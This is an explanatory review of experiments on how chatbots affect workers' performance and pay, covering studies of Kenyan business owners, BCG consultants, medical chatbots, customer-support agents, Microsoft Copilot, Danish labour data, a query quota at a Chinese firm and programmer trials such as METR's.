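Weaker and stronger owners followed different advice. In the control group, 39% of weaker owners mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. The share was about 12 percentage points higher among weaker owners with the adviser. Stronger owners with the adviser described changes more specific to their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a new car wash detergent.

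Discounts and advertising lose money if they don't bring in enough extra sales, so these choices could explain the weaker owners' losses, though Otis and colleagues did not test that link directly. Stronger businesses may also have had more money to spend on good ideas, in which case judgement was only part of their advantage. The researchers had told everyone who was given the adviser that it could be wrong and to think carefully about which suggestions to follow.

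### What could reconcile the results

Otis and colleagues favour the explanation that the quality of the advice varied more in Kenya than in most experiments. The ability to tell good suggestions from bad affects how much people gain when the two are mixed, but matters little when nearly every suggestion is good. *Verified, not generated* (2026) sorts earlier studies in much the same way. Gaps narrowed where the AI reliably supplied expertise, as when a customer-support assistant passed on experienced agents' methods to new ones, and widened where users had to judge what to accept. The Argentine task fits this account, since it had a correct diagnosis and GPT-4.1 already had the report.

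The consultants' trial fits this pattern less well. The consultants had to use judgement, because ChatGPT alone would have failed, yet even those with little coding experience gained a lot. One possible reason is that faulty code often produces an error message within seconds, whereas a shop owner may need weeks to find out that a discount has lost money. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

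How much people gain probably also depends on how much room they have to improve. The German apprentices tended to gain more on tasks where people did badly without AI. Strong businesses had more scope to pull ahead than strong test-takers, because test scores, unlike profits, have a maximum. But this can't explain why the weaker Kenyan businesses lost money, since they presumably had the most room to improve.

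Benzell and Myers offer another explanation, based on which part of the job the chatbot takes over. In their model, a job combines several tasks, and workers delegate a task only if the chatbot does it better than they do. Suppose a report needs both writing and analysis, but the chatbot can only write. The report's quality is the square root of the product of writing skill and analysis skill. A stronger worker has a skill of 9 in both tasks, and a weaker worker has a skill of 4.

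| Chatbot's writing skill | Stronger worker's report | Weaker worker's report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

At first only the weaker worker benefits, and the gap between the two workers shrinks. Once the chatbot writes better than both, both use it, and the same good writing is worth more when combined with the stronger worker's better analysis. If the stronger worker were instead a brilliant analyst who wrote badly, they would use the chatbot first and the gap would widen from the start.

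In the 2026 version of the paper, Benzell and Myers report that in many of the cases they studied, inequality fell and then rose as the technology improved. A gap that narrowed with GPT-4.1 could therefore widen with the models of late 2026. The paper's model can't explain the losses in Kenya, however, because it assumes that people know when the chatbot is better than they are.

Even if chatbots narrow gaps on a given task, pay may not become more equal. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that these experiments give everyone the same task, while junior and senior workers usually do different ones. At a law firm, for example, a junior lawyer drafts memos while a partner manages clients. A trial where both draft memos may find that the junior gains more from a chatbot, but it can't measure whether the firm would then hire fewer juniors.

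## What happens when the chatbot is wrong or people use it badly?

In 2023, management consultants with GPT-4 did better than colleagues without it on a set of product-development tasks, but worse on a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. A capable person and a capable chatbot can do worse together than one of them would alone. People sometimes accept a wrong answer, which researchers call over-reliance, or ignore or spoil a right one, which is under-reliance. They may also leave out something the chatbot needed to know, so even a sensible reply may not fit their situation.

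### A business case designed to mislead GPT-4

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at BCG, about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consultants. Everyone first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4 as it stood in June 2023, or with the same model and a short overview of how to write prompts.

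About half of the consultants (385) did 18 tasks on developing a new shoe, such as thinking of ideas for a sport or market that existing shoes served badly. The other 373 advised an imaginary chief executive on which of the company's brands could grow most. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the numbers meant. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when it had the instructions, the data and the interviews. The researchers and BCG had designed the case so that consultants would do it well but GPT-4 would do it badly without a lot of guidance.

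| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average grade | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: time | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Brand case: coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, grades rose by 30% to 34%. On the brand case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to give the right recommendation, averaging the two GPT-4 groups. The paper's abstract has this as 19%, but relative to the control group's 84% the drop is about 23%. Most people with GPT-4 still got the case right, so many of them must have corrected the model or steered it away from its usual answer.

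The prompt overview did not help people avoid the error and may have made it more likely. Those who received it were about 11 points less likely to be right than those who had only GPT-4, though a difference that large could be due to chance (p = 0.08). They also finished about five minutes sooner, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps learning to write prompts made people more confident in the replies without teaching them to check, but the experiment didn't test this.

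The errors would also have been hard for a manager to catch. Graders who did not know the right answer rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Wrong recommendations from people with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10, while right ones from people without it scored about 6. The score of 7 is imprecise because only 105 people got the case wrong, but GPT-4 raised coherence scores for both right and wrong answers.

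This is a single task that the researchers chose to be misleading. The 19-point loss is evidence of how much harm a chatbot can do to skilled people's work, but it doesn't measure how often such tasks come up. The participants were also early in their careers. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between helpful and harmful uses a "jagged frontier", because tasks that look equally difficult to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. They came up with this framing after registering their plan for the study, and the plan did not describe the tasks in detail.

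In the later BCG trial by Wiles and colleagues, consultants gained a lot from ChatGPT on tasks that the researchers had also designed to be too hard for it. The most likely reason for the difference is how well people did without help. The consultants in the later trial were working outside their field and did poorly on their own, so their results had little room to get worse. Those who did the brand case were doing a familiar kind of work, and 84% of them would have been right without ChatGPT.

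### Faster work of lower quality

Quality can fall on more ordinary tasks too. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* reports a 2025 field experiment in which AI raised quality by 17% on a document task and improved completion times by 34%. On a data task, the AI group's work was 12% lower in quality, and the group saved no significant amount of time.

Klier's experiment at an industrial company is more worrying in one respect, because people saved time even on the task where their work got worse, which was finding information they did not have. An employee who judged the tool by the hours it saved would have no reason to suspect a problem. According to *Who Thinks First?* (2026), Spatharioti and colleagues similarly found that people using search tools built on language models worked faster but relied too much on incorrect results.

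It makes sense that looking things up would be a weak spot. When people ask a chatbot to present something they already know, they can check the result against their own knowledge. If they don't know the answer, they have to judge it by how plausible it sounds or look elsewhere, which uses up some of the time saved. Neither experiment separated this explanation from a simpler one, that the models were worse at those tasks.

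### Where medical conversations go wrong

In a randomised trial in 2024, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some participants could chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any source they would normally turn to. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. That was no better than the control group, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026). Communication was a large part of the problem.

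In the transcripts, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition at some point in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations. So some of the fall from 94.9% happened before the chatbot replied, often because people described only part of the scenario, whereas the models working alone had received the full text. More of the fall happened after the reply, because the chatbots usually suggested several conditions, some of them wrong, and people often left the right one out of their final answer.

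In *SymptomAI* (2026), Google researchers measured how often the right diagnosis was among the first five suggested by Google's Gemini model. They found a gap even without asking people to interpret the replies.

| Material given to Gemini | Number of cases | Right diagnosis in the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Short written cases for testing symptom checkers | 50 | 91.5% |
| Case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 301 | 81.6% |
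| Survey answers from the public | 1,509 | 77.7% |
| Conversations with the public | 1,228 | 72.6% |

Each row covers different cases, so the way people describe their symptoms can't explain the whole difference. Still, the model did better on the journal's case reports, which are known for being difficult and were written by doctors, than on members of the public describing their own symptoms.

A chatbot could recover much of the missing information by asking for it, as a doctor would. On 28 July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested whether newer models did this by giving four cases written by doctors to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One case began with a misspelled message from someone who had been vomiting and suspected food poisoning. Later messages revealed that the person had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, a potentially dangerous combination. None of the three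 models asked about long-term illness or regular medication in its first reply, and all three gave advice on self-care at home.

Across the four cases, the models gave such advice before the patient had answered anything in 9 of 12 conversations. They never gave it that early when they had a standing instruction to ask the most important questions first. Even with the instruction, though, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication straight away. The models did better at responding to danger once they knew about it, correcting 8 of 9 risky plans without the instruction and all 9 with it. Hua and colleagues ran each case once per model and used scripts instead of real patients, so these counts are more illustrations than estimates. Early advice can also be safe, particularly if it comes with warnings about when to seek help.

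A larger trial with real users also suggests that the chatbot's design matters. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 US adults used a chatbot in the Google Health app to prepare for a doctor's appointment. All versions ran on the same model, but some followed a structured series of steps and one had only minimal instructions. Clinicians who did not know which version they were judging preferred the structured ones, and so did the users. But the clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the users', so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that the conversation was good. The trial did not follow people to see whether their care improved.

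Imposing rules on how people use the chatbot is less reliable. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave the same AI tool to 388 employees of a large US retailer. Pairs who had to follow a set procedure for using it together produced worse documents than pairs who used it as they liked.

### What hundreds of experiments add up to

Researchers can compare a person using AI with either the person alone or the AI alone, and much confusion comes from mixing up these two comparisons. Suppose a person alone scores 60, the AI alone scores 80 and the two together score 72. The AI has raised the person's score by 12 points, but the two together score 8 points less than the AI alone, so an employer who cared only about the score would do better to use the AI without the person.

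*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments, comparing people working with AI against people alone and against whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two. They tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when it was better. The analysis is now mainly of historical interest for chatbots because, as *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) notes, most of the systems in it were not generative. Many gave a prediction or recommendation for the person to accept or reject.

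Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis.

| Comparison | 2024: mostly older kinds of AI | October 2026: generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 SD | +0.53 SD |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | -0.23 SD | -0.35 SD |

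The shortfall looks larger for generative AI, but the margins of error overlap, and the experiments covered different tasks. The second figure for 2026 is also based on only 171 results, because few researchers measure how well the AI performs alone. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular job.

The size of the benefit over working alone depended most on whether the AI was better than the person at the task. People improve a lot with a stronger AI but still do worse than the AI alone, which is consistent with the 2024 finding. Combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, and people gained more when the AI explained its answers. These are correlations across experiments that differed in many other ways.

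AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, which updates automatically as new papers appear. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and had a second AI model check more, but they say their own checks were too small for a formal test of reliability. The results closely match those from 2024, which people compiled by hand, and this is some reassurance that the agents did not make serious errors.

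### Do better models solve the problem?

Suppose a person keeps 90% of a chatbot's right answers, replaces the other 10% with wrong ones, and corrects half of the chatbot's wrong answers. If the chatbot is right 60% of the time, then out of every 100 answers the person keeps 54 right ones and corrects 20 wrong ones, ending up with 74 right answers.

| Chatbot's accuracy alone | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy together |
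|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54 | 20 | 74% |
| 90% | 81 | 5 | 86% |
| 99% | 89.1 | 0.5 | 89.6% |

A better chatbot makes this person more accurate in every row. But with the chatbot's help, the person is 14 points more accurate than the weakest chatbot alone and more than 9 points less accurate than the best one alone, because the best chatbot makes hardly any errors for the person to correct and gives many right answers that the person can spoil. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern in 2024. In Merali's experiment on professional writing, people with the strongest models also handed in much worse work than those models produced alone.

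Accepting every answer from the 99% chatbot in this example would work on average, but a chatbot's accuracy varies by task. The BCG consultants used a model that was very good at product ideas and usually wrong about the brands, and nothing in its replies marked the difference. People who stop checking after a run of good answers have no protection when the next one is wrong. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, many people already handed in ChatGPT's output with little or no editing when it ran on GPT-3.5.

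Better models help when the model is right and the user can give it enough information. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly gave half of 68 medical students a language model to use while making diagnoses. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students probably describe a case more completely than Bean and colleagues' participants did, and find it easier to recognise a good suggestion.

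The evidence that errors become harder to notice is less direct. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that GPT-4 made wrong recommendations more persuasive, but they did not compare it with a weaker or stronger model. To settle the question, researchers would have to give people equally wrong answers from older and newer models and count how many they caught. They would also need to repeat the test often because, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues note, a new model can change whether AI does a given task well. The brand case that GPT-4 got wrong in 2023 may well be easy for the models of late 2026, and the consultants would then have to relearn which tasks to check.

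## Do the gains seen in experiments appear in real workplaces?

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that customer-support agents at a large software company resolved 15% more issues per hour once they had an AI assistant. But *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compared Danish workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, and found no effect on pay or hours two years after the release of ChatGPT. Both results can be right, because speeding up one task may have little effect on the job as a whole, and people who get more done don't necessarily earn more.

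### Suggested replies for customer-support agents

Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and used text chat to answer technical questions from small-business owners in the US. During each conversation, their AI assistant showed them suggested replies and links to technical documents, which they could use, edit or ignore. They did not chat with it freely, as people do with ChatGPT. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an older model than any in ChatGPT. Its developers had trained it further on past support conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

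The company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each agent first needed a three-hour training session, and only two people could run the sessions, so members of the same team started at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the staggered start dates to run a difference-in-differences comparison of 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom got the assistant.

One weakness is that managers decided which agents got the assistant first. Agents who later got it were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, while those who never got it resolved 1.7. The estimated gain is 24% when adjusted only for month and location, but it falls to 15%, or 0.3 issues an hour, when agents are compared with their own earlier results and their time in the job is taken into account. An earlier pilot randomly gave the assistant to about half of 50 agents and produced similar results. But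 the researchers had no records of the pilot's control group, so they compared the agents given the assistant with everyone else who lacked it.

The average chat had lasted 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more chats at once. Customers were about as satisfied as before, and the share of problems solved did not change significantly.

New and less skilled agents gained most. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour, and agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues per hour. The most skilled fifth and those with over a year in the job resolved no more than before, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. New agents with the assistant reached 2.5 issues per hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months. The developers trained the assistant to make suggestions modelled on the best agents' methods, which may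 explain much of the difference in gains.

Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average, and the rate was similar for weak and strong agents. The best agents followed more of them over time, even though the quality of their chats had declined slightly. By contrast, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, reports that the weakest fifth of agents followed 39% of AI suggestions and the strongest fifth 18%.

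The assistant sometimes stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, agents still finished chats faster than before they had it, and the benefit was larger for agents who had used it for three months than for those who had used it for one. Only agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the beginning showed this improvement, so they had probably learned something from the suggestions rather than only copying them.

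The size of the improvement is less believable. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages but only 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working, and losing the assistant is unlikely to have made anyone faster. Outages were rare, and the questions asked during them may have been easier than usual. The researchers had no data on whether agents solved the problems in individual chats, so this analysis covers only speed.

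### Microsoft Copilot at 66 companies

Unlike support agents, most office workers divide their time among email, meetings, documents and other tasks. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 such workers at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the workers Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool that can draft text and summarise emails and meetings inside programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. The trial lasted six months at each company. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, and the team measured workers' activity through Microsoft's software.

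The table shows the effect of being offered Copilot and the estimated effect on regular users, meaning people who used it in at least half of the weeks because they had been offered it.

| Hours per week | Average before the trial | Effect of the offer | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | -1.3 | -3.6 |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
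| Work in Word | 1.6 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |

People with Copilot replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they don't seem to have saved time by neglecting email. But the figure of 3.6 hours is probably too high, because it was calculated as if people who used Copilot in fewer than half of the weeks saved no time. If they did save some, part of the gain came from them.

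Regular Copilot users finished co-written documents about 25% sooner, but there was no clear effect on documents they wrote alone. They did not complete significantly more documents. The researchers could not see the content of emails or documents, so they don't know whether the work got better or worse. Some email work may have moved from Outlook to Copilot's separate chat window, which would exaggerate the time saved on email.

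Meetings took as long as before, even though people used Copilot most in Teams. In a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Dillon and colleagues favour the explanation that workers can change how they handle their own email but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. They also suggest that better notes and summaries might lead people to move more work into meetings, which would use up any time saved, but they found little change in the kinds of meetings people attended. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Effects were not clearly different for people with more such colleagues, but even in that group, on average only 37% of close colleagues had it.

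Over 90% of those offered Copilot tried it, but the average person used it in 41% of weeks. Company averages ranged from 6% to 75%. The company a person worked for predicted their use better than how much they had emailed, met and written before the trial. Training or management may explain the difference between companies, but the trial did not experimentally vary either one.

Logs from Copilot's chat window are more recent but weaker evidence. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) estimates that 82% to 89% of the chat window's use is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. Such logs show what people use a chatbot for, but without a control group they can't be used to measure how much time it saves.

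### One person with AI and two without

Dillon and colleagues measured time but not the quality of work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in which evaluators judged the participants' work. The working paper covers 776 professionals, and the version published in 2026 covers 791. The experiment took place in summer 2024, according to One Useful Thing, a newsletter by one of the researchers, and used GPT-4, according to the consultancy The Change Lab.

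Participants spent a working day developing a solution to a real problem in their own part of the business, and the best proposals went to senior managers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

People working alone with AI produced solutions of about the same quality as pairs without it. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, while people with AI produced more balanced proposals whatever their background. AI therefore seems to have supplied some of what a colleague from the other department would have added. People with AI also reported more positive emotions than people working alone without it. The improvement in solutions came mainly from better initial ideas, and AI did little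 to help people choose the best of their ideas.

On this task, one employee with AI did roughly the work of two without it. That is a large gain, but it came from a single day on the early stages of product development, which suit a chatbot well. The pairs were also formed for the experiment, and colleagues who have worked together for years might be harder to match. The experiment did not cover later stages, such as testing a product and persuading other departments to support it.

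### Pay and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard looked for effects across whole jobs. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. In late 2024, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the second survey. They linked the survey answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. Participants used whatever chatbots they liked, so the results cover many models from that period.

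By then, about 40% of workers at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots had used one for work, and 7% did so daily. Where employers encouraged their use and provided both a company chatbot and training, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. In those workplaces, 19% of users said they saved more than an hour a day. The average time saving was much lower, at 3%, according to an earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025).

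A difference-in-differences analysis compared users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived. The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the 2026 version of the paper rules out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who reported large benefits. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost staff at similar rates to others. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations declined, but employers that had adopted chatbots did not account for the decline.

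Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. This difference in earnings growth is weak evidence of an effect of chatbots, because people often change occupation to get better pay.

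These workers chose whether to use chatbots, which makes difference-in-differences less reliable. The method would also miss any effect shared by users and non-users. If chatbots lowered everyone's pay equally throughout an occupation, for example, the estimated effect would still be zero.

### How a 40% saving becomes 3%

A large saving on one task can be a small share of a working week. Suppose someone works 40 hours a week and spends 3.2 of them (8%) on short writing tasks like those in Noy and Zhang's experiment, where ChatGPT saved about 40% of the time. At that rate, the person saves 77 minutes, which is 3.2% of the week and close to the Danish average. If checking the chatbot's facts takes 15 of those minutes, the saving falls to 2.6%.

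The same calculation helps compare the workplace studies. The table assumes that people in the Copilot trial worked 40 hours a week and that support agents spent their whole shift on chats. Resolving 15% more issues per hour means spending about 13% less time on each one.

| Case | Share of the week on the task | Time saved on the task | Share of the week saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented writer | 8% | 40% | 3% |
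| Offered Copilot: email | 29% | 11% | 3% |
| Regular Copilot users: email | 29% | 31% | 9% |
| Support agents: chats | 100% | 13% | 13% |

The support agents saved a much smaller share of the time each task took than the hypothetical writer did, but a far larger share of their working week, because the assistant helped with nearly everything they did. This is one reason not to apply results from call centres to other jobs.

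If the invented writer uses the 77 minutes for equally useful work, their output rises by about 3%, but their pay may rise by less. If their employer passes on a third of the increase, their pay rises by 1%, which is too little for the 2026 Danish estimates to distinguish from zero. Humlum and Vestergaard likewise attributed their result to modest time savings that mostly did not reach workers' wages. The Danish data are good evidence against a large early effect on pay, but they don't contradict the experiments. The models of late 2026 can help with much more of the working week than those of 2024, so the 3% figure may well be out of date.

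### Requiring 200 queries a month

Employers who want a larger effect can try to make people use the chatbot more. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that penalized employees for using its chatbot too little. In March 2025 the company gave its office, sales and research staff an assistant that ran on DeepSeek models and could search internal documents and customer records. Only 15% tried it in the first month. The company then required about 5,000 employees to send it at least 200 queries a month. Those who missed the target got a warning, and repeated failures could bring a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

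By the end of June, 59% had used the assistant at least once, but many were only trying to reach the target. Of the monthly totals above zero, 12% were exactly 200 and 95% were no higher than 220. Use was more than twice as high on the last working days of the month as in the first half. The researchers classified the queries with a language model, which they checked against human judgements, and counted 31% as exact repeats or unrelated to work.

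In July the company lowered the target to 100, after employees complained that 200 took too long. Headquarters announced the change in a memo, which some branches took as an order and others as a suggestion. Nineteen branches switched at once and 15 kept the old target until at least December, so Gong and colleagues could estimate the effect of the lower target by comparing how outcomes changed in the two groups (difference-in-differences).

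| Outcome per employee per month | Effect of lowering the target |
|---|---|
| All queries | -28.7 (30%) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | -26.0 |
| Other queries | -2.7 (not significant) |
| Sales, for sales staff only | +7% |

About 90% of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task, so the company lost little useful activity. The effect on sales is less certain because the more than 500 sales staff studied worked in only eight branches, and the margin of error runs from roughly 1% to 13%. The time saved seems too small to explain a 7% rise. Even at five minutes each, the 29 missing queries would have taken under two and a half hours a month. Staff may have gained more than those hours suggest if rushing to meet the target at the end of the month had kept them from closing sales, but the researchers could not test this.

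The branches were not randomly assigned, though those that switched and those that did not had followed similar trends beforehand. All of them had the assistant and some target throughout, so the study can't show whether the assistant itself raised sales or whether having no target would have been better still. It does show that an employer can't treat the number of queries as a measure of useful work once employees have to meet a quota.

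### What chatbots did for an online retailer

Companies also give chatbots to their customers and can then measure the effect directly in sales. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analysed seven randomised experiments that a large international online retailer ran between September 2023 and June 2024. They had detailed sales data for five, of which only the first used a chatbot. The others used generative AI in the background.

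| Use of AI | What the control group got | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering questions before a purchase | A message saying that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreting and translating searches | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Existing descriptions, if any | +2.1% |
| Writing phone notifications | Mostly standard messages written by staff | +1.6% (not significant) |
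| Rewriting titles of Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | -4.5% (not significant) |

The chatbot's effect was large in large part because the control group got no help at all. In another comparison, the chatbot did about as well as human staff. Customers who had the chatbot and could also be transferred to a person spent 11.5% more than those served only by people, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. A retailer that already answers every question would therefore probably gain much less than 16.3%, and perhaps nothing if it only replaces its staff with the chatbot.

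Some of the smaller effects may also reflect the way the retailer used AI. Only about 40% of the customers in the treatment group for phone notifications received AI-written ones, which would make the effect look smaller. The model that rewrote advert titles had no special training for advertising, and Fang and colleagues think it may have left out words that shoppers search for. For the remaining two experiments, they had only the retailer's own analyses. The retailer reported 15% more success in contesting customers' payment disputes and a 5.2% rise in satisfaction when AI translated support chats, but did not report whether either result was statistically significant.

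Sales rose because more people bought something, not because buyers spent more. With the pre-purchase chatbot, the share of customers who bought rose from about 6% to just over 7%. Customers did not return more products or leave worse reviews, so there is no sign that the chatbot led people to make purchases they regretted. Together, the four uses with positive estimates added roughly $5 in sales per customer per year. Some of those sales may have come from competing retailers, in which case each retailer would gain less once its competitors had similar tools.

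## Why do studies of programmers disagree?

In a 2022 experiment, programmers with an AI tool finished a small task in 56% less time than programmers without one. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The two studies used different tools, tasks and kinds of programmer, and nobody has varied these one at a time to find out which mattered most. A follow-up to the 2025 trial was inconclusive, largely because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

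AI tools for programmers mostly take one of three forms. Code completion suggests the next few lines as the programmer types. A chat window answers questions and writes code on request. A coding agent edits files and runs programs by itself until it finishes a task. None of the main studies tested chat alone, so they provide only indirect evidence about chatbots.

### Code completion on a small task and at three companies

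*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 95 freelance programmers, recruited in May and June 2022. The researchers asked each one to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and paid $160 to the fastest and $20 to the slowest. 45 programmers, chosen at random, could use GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's Codex model and at that time only completed code. The other 50 could search the web as usual. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it.

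The margin of error on the 56% time saving is wide, from 21% to 89%, and the averages leave out the 25 people who did not finish. The task also suited the tool because it was small and self-contained, and it came with 12 automatic tests that showed participants whether their code worked. Peng and colleagues did not measure code quality in any other way. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

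Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied programmers using Copilot in their ordinary jobs. They combined randomised trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran between September 2022 and December 2023, with 4,867 programmers in all. At the time, Copilot worked as code completion. The researchers counted pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. They estimated that Copilot increased adopters' weekly pull requests by 26%, and the 2026 version in *Management Science* gives the same figure.

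That estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Because the researchers gave more weight to more precise results, Microsoft accounts for nearly two thirds of the average. The evidence on code quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved more of the code after programmers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture attempts to compile code succeeded less often. Less experienced programmers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it.

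If working hours stayed the same, completing 26% more pull requests means spending about 21% less time on each, a much smaller gain than in the web-server experiment. Some of the increase may also come from splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, though Cui and colleagues expect the usual size of a pull request to stay fairly stable within a company.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

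METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoided the problem of counting by having programmers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants worked on large open-source projects, whose code is public and often has many contributors. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

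Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Because the same developers worked under both rules, differences in ability can't easily explain the result. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, and reported how long each took, including time spent on any changes reviewers requested. Most also recorded their screens.

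When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat window and an agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows what the developers and outside experts expected, what the developers believed afterwards, and what METR measured.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
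|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | -39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | -38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | -24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | -20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they wrongly expected AI to speed them up, and they still believed it had after dozens of hours of work. In the web-server experiment, people instead underestimated the benefit, guessing that Copilot raised productivity by 35% when the measured gain was larger. Self-reported time savings, including the 3% average in the Danish surveys, should therefore be treated with some caution.

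### What might have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on ten. The study had only 16 developers, so comparisons between subgroups are rough and these findings are suggestive at best.

Two likely reasons AI slowed the developers in METR's study are that their codebases were large and complicated, and that they knew a great deal about the code that nobody had written down, so the AI often lacked information they had. The developers also slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, which fits the consultants' trials, where people had more to gain from AI on unfamiliar work. METR's result is therefore weak evidence about programmers who are starting a new project or learning a new library.

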